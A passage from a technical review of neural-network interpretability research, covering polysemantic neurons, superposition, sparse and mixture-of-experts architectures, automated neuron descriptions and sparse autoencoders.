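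Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training. They started the biases at around −1, low enough that no neuron fired. A network with no active neurons can't learn, so they made the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They stopped the shrinking halfway through training, after which the network minimised only its original loss. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested. The method also worked when some features were much more common than others.

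On the harder task of computing absolute values, the negative start worked only with a high learning rate or a slower shrinking of the biases. The team also tried SoLU but abandoned those experiments because the networks behaved so differently.

Even the best networks kept some polysemantic neurons that responded to most of the features. The number of these neurons roughly matched the number of input dimensions, with 33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128. Together they pass on a rough linear copy of the input, which the network uses to adjust its confidence in its answers.

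The test for monosemanticity is also fairly lenient because it uses one feature at a time. A threshold can hide a neuron's weak responses to single features, but the neuron may fire when several of those features occur together. In the estimate above, this would happen on 2 or 3% of examples.

### The price of extra neurons

With more than 512 neurons, networks that started with negative biases had a lower loss than those that didn't. With 256 to 512 they did slightly worse, and with 128 or fewer there was no visible difference.

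More neurons require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that an ordinary layer did better with the same amount of computation. The features also had to be sparse. Monosemantic neurons became rare as the number of active features per example approached the number of input dimensions, and had almost disappeared when there were twice as many active features as input dimensions.

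A designer of a language model can't check whether these conditions hold, because nobody has a list of the model's features to count.

### Only one neuron at a time

Jermyn and Schiefer also co-wrote "Towards Monosemanticity", which reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Bricken and colleagues had first expected that a model without superposition would be possible, and thought it would be valuable for research even though it would predict text much worse. They tried several times to train one by forcing activations to be sparse. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time.

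This rules out superposition, which needs combinations of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The paper describes these experiments in a few sentences, without model sizes, ratings or example neurons, so its argument depends mainly on a calculation that explains the result.

Gurnee and colleagues use "superposition" more broadly and would still apply it to these models, because they include cases where a single neuron represents several features by itself. For example, a neuron could respond to both Python code and romance novels. The two almost never occur together, and the residual stream may already contain information about which is present, so later layers could distinguish the two cases. The two groups therefore disagree about whether to call this superposition, but both would call the neuron polysemantic.

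### The cross-entropy argument

Bricken and colleagues base their calculation on a model with one neuron, which is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token).

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present. The rest of the time it must divide its probability equally among three tokens, so its loss is

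(1/4) × 0 + (3/4) × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose from:

(1/2) × ln 2 + (1/2) × ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because it halves the number of possibilities every time, while a neuron reserved for A gives a perfect answer only a quarter of the time.

The advantage grows with the number of features. If the neuron fires on a fraction p of examples, it reduces the loss by

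H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is largest when p is 1/2. With 100 equally common features, a neuron for one feature lowers the loss from 4.61 to 4.55. A neuron that fires on 50 of them lowers it to 3.91.

The formula also shows that cross-entropy favours neurons that fire about half of the time, whether or not they are polysemantic. Suppose A is present in half of all examples and B, C and D in a sixth each. Firing on A alone then gives a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for firing on A and B. A very common feature can therefore get its own neuron, but most features of language are far too rare for that.

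### What happens with more neurons

Now suppose the model has three neurons, still with no more than one active at a time. If one fires on A, one on B, one on C and none on D, every feature has its own signal and the loss is zero. The only other arrangements that do as well leave a different feature without a neuron, so the neurons must be monosemantic. If exactly one neuron had to fire every time, the model would need a fourth neuron for D.

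With 100 features and nine neurons, sharing neurons between features again gives a much lower loss. Nine monosemantic neurons give a loss of 0.91 × ln 91 ≈ 4.10. If each neuron instead covers ten features, and the last ten are represented by no neuron firing, the loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. With 99 neurons, the model could again reach zero loss by giving each neuron a single feature. The argument therefore applies only when there are too few neurons to do this, which is also the condition for superposition.

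Allowing only one active neuron at a time makes this shortage much worse, because a token in real text has many features at once. With 10 languages, 50 topics and 10 grammatical roles, an ordinary layer could represent these with 70 neurons and activate three of them on each token. A layer with only one active neuron would need 5,000, one for each combination. The experiments by Bricken and colleagues show that preventing superposition is not enough to make neurons monosemantic. They don't show what would happen in a layer with millions of neurons and, say, 20 active at once.

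### Why squared error is different

Jermyn and colleagues trained their networks on squared error, which helps explain why the networks could reach the same loss with monosemantic or polysemantic neurons. Suppose the one-neuron model must output four numbers, with a 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others. Its best output is the average of the possible answers, such as (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) when the neuron's activation only narrows the feature down to A or B.

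| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under squared error, the two ways of using the neuron are equally good. In general, a group of m features, out of K, that the model can't distinguish from one another adds (m − 1)/K to the squared error and (m ln m)/K to the cross-entropy. The squared error grows by the same amount with each feature added to a group, so the total doesn't depend on how the features are divided among a fixed number of groups. The cross-entropy grows by more with each added feature, so one large group adds more to it than several small ones.

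Unequal importance can break the tie in favour of a monosemantic neuron. If errors on A count double, a neuron that fires on A alone still gives a loss of 0.50, but one that fires on A and B gives 0.63. Bricken and colleagues mention this possibility, but point out that it doesn't help language models, which learn from cross-entropy. Squared error doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons either, since the toy models of Elhage and colleagues minimised it and still developed polysemantic ones.

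### From one neuron to a language model

Two simplifications in the example probably make it understate the pressure towards polysemantic neurons. One is that its neurons are only on or off, while real neurons can take a range of values. Suppose a single neuron has activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four features. The model gives token k the score 5(2ak − k²), where a is the activation and k runs from 0 to 3. For each token, this score is a multiple of a plus a constant, which is the only form that one neuron's output vector and an offset can produce. The correct token always scores at least 5 points more than any other, and the average loss is about 0.01. One graded neuron can therefore represent all four features almost perfectly.

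The example also leaves out the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues point out that later layers may be able to use it to distinguish which feature activated a shared neuron, which would make sharing less harmful.

Bricken and colleagues called the architectural approach fundamentally non-viable, which is a stronger claim than the example supports. Their calculation gives good reason to expect polysemantic neurons in any language model with fewer neurons than useful features. It doesn't rule out a model with enough neurons to give each useful feature its own, or one in which a much larger share of neurons are monosemantic.

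In theory, a wide enough network can guarantee one concept per neuron. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes a toy network made of many small sub-networks, or experts, with one active at a time. Each possible set of m features gets its own expert, in which every feature has its own neuron. The network makes no errors as long as no more than m features are active at once. But with 100 features and m = 3, it needs 161,700 experts.

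### Mixtures of experts

Many recent language models use a less extreme form of this design for efficiency. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. This is equivalent to a very wide MLP layer with most neurons switched off on any given token.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, modified such a layer to make its neurons more readable. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside the experts and a router that tends to select experts with few active neurons. They trained small models on records of chess games, because the position of the pieces gives an objective list of features to look for. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that best predicted it and recorded its F1 score. The average of these scores is the "coverage" in the table.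 "Reconstruction" measures how well the neurons can be used to recover the whole board.

| Type of layer | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary, with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All four models used the same number of parameters per token, and MoE-X predicted moves slightly better than the ordinary model. SoLU did worse than GELU on every measure, although human raters had preferred SoLU neurons in language models. Nearly all the gain in coverage came from using experts, while the changes specific to MoE-X mainly improved reconstruction.

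Some of the gain may also come from having more neurons to search for the best match to each property, since the layers with experts had 16,384 neurons in total and the others had 4,096. An average F1 of 0.43 is still low, so even in MoE-X, the best neuron for a typical property of the board did not reliably detect it.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) applied Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probing method to 12 existing language models, none of which had been designed to be interpretable. They tested 58 features, including parts of speech and elements of code. Single neurons in mixture-of-experts models often detected a feature almost perfectly, while ordinary models usually needed several neurons. The advantage was greater in models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token. It also held when they compared OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion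 parameters on each token, with OLMo, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

This is the most direct evidence on single neurons in large models, but the comparison is biased towards the experts. For each feature, Herbst and colleagues picked the best result across all experts and layers, and they tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it. If 95% of those tokens have the feature, a probe that always predicts the feature has an F1 of 0.97. Rebalancing the examples after routing would prevent this. The test also can't show what else a neuron responds to in ordinary text, and Herbst and colleagues don't claim that the experts are completely monosemantic.

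They also concluded that whole experts perform specific tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX documents, and that short descriptions written by a language model fit most experts well. *RouterInterp* (2026) examined the router's choices and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the features most closely associated with a single expert were often unrelated. An expert contains many neurons, so it could handle several unrelated subjects even if each of its neurons had one meaning.

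### Experts with a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to a single neuron. For each token, a router selects eight neurons from a very large pool, and the layer computes

output = Σ gᵢ (rᵢ · x) wᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected neurons. Here gᵢ is the weight that the router gives to neuron i, rᵢ is its input weights and wᵢ is its output vector. The full layer adds up several such sums. These "neurons" are unusual because they have no nonlinear activation function. Only the router's selection is nonlinear.

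In models with up to 4 billion parameters, the design predicted text competitively with ordinary and mixture-of-experts layers trained with the same amount of computation. However, this comparison matched arithmetic operations rather than time, and current chips are much better at dense calculations. Adding a nonlinear function to the design's neurons raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 18.2 to at least 20.6.

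Schug examined readability only in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and looked at the groups of neurons selected for each token rather than individual neurons. The groups formed clusters for names, pronouns and punctuation, and the group for "dog" resembled those for other animals. In prompts such as "The turtle was", Schug also replaced the router's choices with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the model's prediction partway towards the other noun's adjective, so the groups do affect the model's output.

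All of this is consistent with the 2023 conclusion. A group of eight neurons can have a clear meaning even if each neuron belongs to many unrelated groups, just as letters can spell meaningful words without having meanings of their own.

### Models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between neurons instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in their sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations. Spreading a feature over many neurons becomes difficult when each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

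The models learned to predict Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, the team searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. A circuit here is a set of neurons and other single channels, and the weights that connect them. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

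The circuit for closing strings used two MLP neurons. One responded to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other distinguished single from double marks. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. These two neurons and the two attention channels they worked with had only 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which belonged to the circuit.

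These readable models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. A later post by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this overhead "terrible" and describes the need to train new models as another drawback. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results, but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect how the full model computes its answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing activations at their average is an imperfect test.

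Small circuits also don't require monosemantic neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 200 MLP neurons almost fully accounted for how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. A circuit includes only what a neuron contributes to one task, so the same neuron may do something unrelated on other text.

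The same caution applies to *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which reports monosemantic neurons and small circuits in a model trained on children's stories. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons gave the expected next word at least 95% of its usual probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The model's neurons may be monosemantic, but it is also less likely to run short of neurons, because such simple stories probably contain far fewer features than ordinary text.

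*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights rather than neurons. It found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues checked the parts of their own circuits on a wide range of code and found that only some had a single meaning. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also served other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Bricken and colleagues would have predicted this, since the models were trained with cross-entropy loss. Gao and colleagues consider two explanations. A small amount of superposition may always be an advantage, or their layers may be too narrow, with thousands of neurons where sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. Training much wider versions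 would help to decide between these explanations.

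## Why did reading neurons one at a time stall?

By 2023 researchers could describe some neurons in language models quite well, but they could not combine these descriptions into an explanation of a whole model. Changing the architecture had only partly helped. Most neurons in ordinary models were hard to interpret, both for human readers and for GPT-4 when it was used to try to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

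### A method that needs no hidden activations

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues avoided interpreting hidden vectors in attention-only transformers by multiplying out the model's matrices, a step they call path expansion. Let t be the current token and tⱼ the token at position j, each written as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 elsewhere. A one-layer model without an MLP gives the possible next tokens these scores:

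scores = W_U W_E t + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕⱼ W_U Vₕ W_E tⱼ

W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Vₕ determines what attention head h copies from one position to another, and Aₕⱼ is the head's attention weight on position j.

The product W_U W_E is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. It captures common pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each head adds another table, which records how an attended token changes the score of every possible next token. These entries link input tokens directly to output tokens, so their meaning is clear from the start. The attention weights come from applying a softmax to scores from another table of token pairs. In two-layer models, the same approach revealed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

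This expansion fails for an MLP neuron because the neuron's output can't be divided into one part per path. Suppose the current token contributes −2 to a ReLU neuron's input and an earlier token contributes 3. The neuron's activation is ReLU(−2 + 3) = 1, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results would give ReLU(−2) + ReLU(3) = 3.

In a one-layer model, a researcher can calculate how each token affects a neuron's input and how the neuron affects the output scores. In a deeper model, a neuron's input also includes the output of earlier MLP layers, so the researcher also needs to know what those layers' neurons represent. Elhage and colleagues thought this approach could work if they could interpret the neurons, but they found it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons than about attention heads. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through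 the model, which often responded to short phrases with similar meanings.

### Failures that seldom reached print

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had made almost no progress on the early MLP layers of ordinary models, despite significant effort. Other researchers had told them that they found MLP neurons difficult too, and the team mentioned these conversations because negative results often go unpublished. In a February 2023 note added to the 2021 paper, they called their lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. They were relieved that Black and colleagues had also found typical neurons to be polysemantic.

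These statements are useful testimony, but the team did not publish a count of the neurons it had tried and failed to understand. Its raters' figure of 35% for ordinary neurons does not contradict the reported failures, because it covers all layers and comes from a quick look at the examples that activated each neuron most strongly.

Elhage and colleagues did not know why some other groups had reported more success, but suggested differences in the models, the methods or the definition of "interpretable". The definition must explain some of the difference in reported success, since Geva's students applied a much looser standard than the SoLU raters.

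### Having GPT-4 describe the neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the reading in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023). They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron, with the activation on each token, and asked for a short description. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and some text, and had it predict, or "simulate", the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score was the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a:

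score = cov(s, a) / (sd(s) × sd(a))

A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, though Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700. Most of these well-described neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to describe many of the neurons that the researchers did find interesting. The method also worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to describe.

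Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them. They also rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when the researchers trained the model under study with a different activation function. But GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than human-written ones.

A neuron can score low without being polysemantic. As OpenAI pointed out, it might represent a single concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 might also have missed a simple pattern, or written a good description but simulated the neuron badly from it. The scores measure how well this procedure worked, so we cannot infer from them what share of GPT-2 XL's neurons have several meanings.

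### What a high score leaves open

A description can also score high when it is too broad. EleutherAI notes that simulation favours such descriptions, and gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If a ten-token text contains "don't stop" and no other "stop", the description "the word 'stop'" predicts every activation correctly and scores 1. If one of the other tokens were also "stop", with no "don't" or "won't" before it, the score would fall to 0.67. A small test set will usually miss such cases, as in the earlier example of a neuron that activates only on "2000".

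According to Huang and colleagues, each score came from only ten passages, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. When they tested 300 high-scoring descriptions more strictly, they found many errors and an average F1 of 0.56. The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's scores, so a higher GPT-4 score did not indicate a more accurate description within this group. This may be partly because all 300 had GPT-4 scores in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1.

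Vague wording in the descriptions was another difficulty. More than 30% of the descriptions in the full dataset contained the phrase "related to". One was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for describing neurons.

They also tested whether descriptions could identify the neurons a model uses for a concept. Single neurons had shown almost no effect, so they tried groups. They chose four concepts, numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered 27% of all descriptions. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions supported it and selected the top few per cent. They then swapped in those neurons' activations from a different prompt. If the neurons represent locations,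 for example, the swap should change the capital city the model names.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, though the descriptions helped somewhat with numbers. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept's tokens had far more effect. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. The comparison slightly favored these neurons, because the researchers measured the tracking on the test prompts themselves. But it shows that relevant neurons existed and that selecting by description mostly missed them.

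Even that top 20% is 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, Huang and colleagues had to change neurons in several consecutive layers to see an effect.

### Graphs instead of sentences

*Neuron to Graph*, also from May 2023, replaced the written description with a diagram of tokens. The program takes a text that strongly activates a neuron and finds the token where the activation peaks. It adds back the earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half its original value, which shows how much context the neuron needs. It then blanks out each remaining token to see which ones matter, and uses another language model to suggest substitutes. Finally, it merges the results into a graph. Unrelated phrases that activate the same neuron often appear as separate pieces of the graph.

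One neuron in the fifth layer responded to "category: reptiles" when the text also contained "idae", the ending of animal family names such as Gekkonidae (geckos). This combination would have been harder to notice in a list of whole passages.

The program processed all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer SoLU model in about 48 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. Because the graphs have a fixed format, the researchers could also search them. They found a neuron that seemed to respond to any repeated sequence of tokens, and 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs overlapped by more than 90%. These duplicates could result from superposition or from dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off and so makes spare copies useful.

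The researchers expected the graphs' poor results in later layers to become a bigger problem in larger models.

### How firmly was each obstacle established?

Several difficulties contributed to the impasse, and the evidence for some was much stronger than for others.

Huang and colleagues had shown by experiment that many plausible descriptions of neurons were wrong. The claim that nobody could ever confirm a correct description rests instead on an argument from Gurnee and colleagues that a neuron may have a second meaning too rare to appear in any practical sample. The argument is persuasive, but it applies to almost any claim about a large model, including claims about learned features. Researchers can still gain confidence in a description by testing it in several ways, as they did with the German neuron in Pythia.

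**Some features are spread across several neurons, so no single neuron reveals them.** The three "social security" neurons showed this for one phrase in one model. The weak effects of single neurons in GPT-2 XL are consistent with it, but redundancy could also explain them, as it does for the six neurons in Llama that determine a word after "an". The claim that most features are spread out this way was a judgement, because nobody had a list of features to check.

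The number of neurons was a less serious obstacle than it first appears. At 90 seconds each, one person would need 125,000 hours to look at GPT-3's roughly five million neurons, or about 60 years of full-time work, which a large company could pay for. Automation later made descriptions much cheaper to produce, but it didn't lower the cost of producing good ones.

Elhage and colleagues argued that even a correct label for every neuron would not make a model such as GPT-3 understandable as a whole, because people would still need a way to organise or summarise millions of labels. They called this one of the major open problems. Nobody could test the claim without a complete set of labels, but the number of connections between neurons supports it. Each pair of neurons in different layers has a virtual weight, and GPT-2 XL has about 46 billion such pairs, roughly 30 times its number of parameters.

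Labeling a neuron by the inputs that activate it also leaves its role unclear. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. Elhage and colleagues had found neurons whose output vectors point almost opposite to their input weights, which may mean that they delete information from the residual stream. Describing the texts that activate such a neuron would not reveal this.

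In vision models, researchers had simplified some circuits by as much as 50 times by treating neurons as variants of one another, such as detectors for the same curve at different angles. Elhage and colleagues noticed a similar family in language models, in which each neuron responds to a particular word in a particular language, but they did not develop this into a method.

Automatic descriptions have improved since 2023. Researchers have fine-tuned language models to write descriptions and to simulate neurons, then kept the best of several candidate descriptions. Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five descriptions instead of one. These methods make accurate descriptions easier to produce and allow a neuron to have several meanings. But they cannot reveal a feature that is visible only across many neurons, and describing more accurately when a neuron activates does not explain how the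 model uses that activation. Searching for groups of neurons that influence the same prediction, as the Llama study did, addresses this last problem more directly.

### Breaking up the activations after training

If a model represents features as combinations of neurons, researchers can look for those combinations instead of interpreting each neuron. Under superposition, this means finding more directions than the layer has dimensions. This set of directions is called a dictionary, and finding it is called dictionary learning.

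Researchers had already applied the idea to word embeddings. One decomposition of the vector for "apple" contained parts for fruit, desserts, living things and mobile technology. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended this to a transformer, the 12-layer version of BERT. They took the vectors that each layer outputs and assumed that

x = Φα + ε

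where the columns of Φ are the dictionary's directions, α gives the strength of each direction in x, and ε is a small error. The strengths cannot be negative, and a penalty on their sum keeps most of them at zero.

The penalty matters because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows many descriptions of the same vector. The three directions in the earlier toy example are spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. The vector (1, 0) is the first direction with strength 1. It is also the sum of all three with strengths 2, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three cancel out. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the simpler description has the lower penalty.

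Yun and colleagues found a direction for the verb "left", as in "he left the house". In the earliest layer, its strongest examples mixed several senses of the word, but by layer 4 they all used "left" as this verb. A classifier that used only this direction's strength distinguished the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another direction responded to measurements converted in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres. None of its top 200 examples in layers 4 and 6 had this pattern, but 95.5% did in layer 10.

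They also edited sentences to test a direction that they interpreted as detecting several adjectives in a row. Its strength was 9.5 on a review that called songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". Replacing those adjectives with negative ones such as "annoying" lowered it to 8.2, and using neutral ones such as "electronic" lowered it to 6.2. Removing three of the original adjectives lowered it only to 7.8. The direction may therefore respond partly to expressions of opinion, so a learned direction can be as hard to label as a neuron.

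Most of the paper's other evidence consists of top-activating examples, which can make even random directions in BERT look meaningful. Yun and colleagues reported that BERT's own coordinates had no clear meaning, but they studied the residual stream, where this is expected, rather than MLP neurons.

The toy models of September 2022 gave researchers a stronger reason to try dictionary learning. That December, Lee Sharkey, who had co-written the polytope paper, and two colleagues published preliminary results in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They used a small network with one hidden layer:

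c = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = Dc

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ cᵢ

The network is trained to reconstruct an activation vector x from a list of feature strengths c, using the columns of D as the dictionary. The penalty λ keeps most strengths at zero. Yun's method solved a separate optimisation problem for each vector, which could take hundreds of steps. A sparse autoencoder finds the strengths with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so it is much easier to apply to large datasets.

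The first test used artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The autoencoder recovered almost all of the true directions, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary. This was surprising because a network could also reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too weak.

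Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Conjecture looked for indirect signs that its method had found them. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. The team reasoned that correct dictionaries would agree, while incorrect ones could differ in many ways. When the team applied the method to MLP activations in a small six-layer model, the results differed too much from those on artificial data to show whether it had found real features. The team published its incomplete findings so that others could start work.

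*Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the artificial-data results and mentioned a later update that showed promise on extremely small language models. It also noted a replication by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, who later co-wrote "Towards Monosemanticity". In September 2023, a month before that paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used OpenAI's automated scoring to assess learned features.

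Dictionary learning offered a way to find features spread over several neurons, but it increased the number of things to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that one public collection of autoencoders, trained on two models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, would require tens of millions of descriptions. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, the number could reach hundreds of millions or billions.

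## Are learned dictionary features better units than neurons?

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed that a sparse autoencoder could find features in an MLP layer that were far easier to understand than the layer's neurons. Researchers then largely switched from interpreting neurons to interpreting learned features. In later comparisons on larger models, learned features had less of an advantage. A 2025 study found MLP neurons nearly as interpretable as learned features on a standard benchmark, and a 2026 study found them just as useful for tracing how a model chooses a verb.

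### A dictionary for 512 neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a vector of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a candidate feature, and researchers can study its strength on a token as they would a neuron's activation.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they mainly studied one with 4,096. Their best-documented feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens that activated the feature, 81% were in Arabic script. The share was 98% among tokens that activated it above a strength of 5, and 25% among those that barely activated it. Subtracting the feature from the layer's activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

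A researcher examining individual neurons would almost certainly have missed the Arabic script feature. Its direction has 27 neurons with weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest are negative, so the feature lowers the activation of those neurons. Across every neuron's 20 strongest examples, only one example is in Arabic script. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. The same neuron is the closest match to a feature for Hebrew script, with a correlation of just 0.1. Superposition would predict this sharing, because a token rarely belongs to two languages at once.

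The team picked these features because simple rules can recognise the text that activates them, so the features may not be typical. In a replication published with the paper, Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a similar one-layer model and measured how widely each feature was spread over neurons. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the features, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% involved many neurons. Nanda also found that the neurons formed a privileged basis, so the features were not spread over them entirely at random.

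### Ratings of features and neurons

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 units on a scale from 0 to 14. A high score required a confident, specific interpretation that fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens it made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

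Anthropic's model Claude also predicted activations more accurately from descriptions of features than from descriptions of neurons. In another test, Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and judged whether that unit would make a particular token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gap in the human ratings is so large that using a single rater can hardly explain all of it. But a layer with 512 neurons is an extreme case. The model learned from 100 billion tokens of varied text and had very few neurons to represent what it learned, so under superposition its neurons should be unusually mixed. The features were also active less often than the neurons, which left less activity for a description to explain. On random text, 88% of feature activations were zero, compared with 54% for neurons. The ratings also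 excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they never fired or fired on fewer than one in a million examples.

Features also leave out part of what the layer does, whereas the neurons together account for all of it. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. The team considers such percentages too generous because they compare the reconstruction with a model that has no MLP layer.

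A month earlier, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had reported similar results for models with several layers. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, learned features scored far higher under OpenAI's automated scoring method than random directions, the model's own coordinates, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared in the last.

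These results came from the residual stream, where nobody expected individual coordinates to be meaningful, so they provide little evidence about neurons. In the MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues found that many features were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons.

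*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) has a similar limitation, because the "neurons" it compares with SAE features are entries of a layer's hidden state, not of the MLP's hidden vector. It measured how much a unit's activations for different concepts overlap in Gemma-2-2B, and found less overlap for SAE features than for these entries.

### High scores from a network with random weights

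An SAE might find patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The shuffled model's features had a higher median automated score for predicting activations than the trained model's features.

The shuffled model had many features that fired on just one token, such as "span" or "file". A language model can describe such a feature in a few words and predict its activations almost perfectly. The shuffled model's other features scored about as badly as neurons. A feature can therefore get a high automated score because it is trivial to describe, even if it is unrelated to what the model has learned.

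The trained model did do better on other tests. The human rater gave its features higher scores, and Claude could predict which tokens they promoted, while its predictions for the shuffled model were no better than chance. The token predictions are stronger evidence than the activation scores, because the SAE learns only from the layer's activations and not from how later weights turn them into predictions. If a feature activates on Arabic text and also makes Arabic tokens more likely, SAE training alone cannot have produced that match.

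### Neurons on a standard benchmark

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether SAEs improve on what a model already contains. Following Geva and colleagues, they treated each neuron as a key-value pair, and they evaluated neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They also tested transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a wide hidden layer in which few units are active at a time, which makes it a more readable substitute for the MLP layer.

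The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The layer has 9,216 neurons, and the SAE and the transcoder each had 16,384 features. In the second row, the ten largest activations on each token are kept and the rest are set to zero. "Automatic interpretability" is how accurately a language model predicts where a unit will be active from a description of the unit. "Probing" is the accuracy of classifiers that use only a few units. The last column comes from a separate rating by one of the authors.

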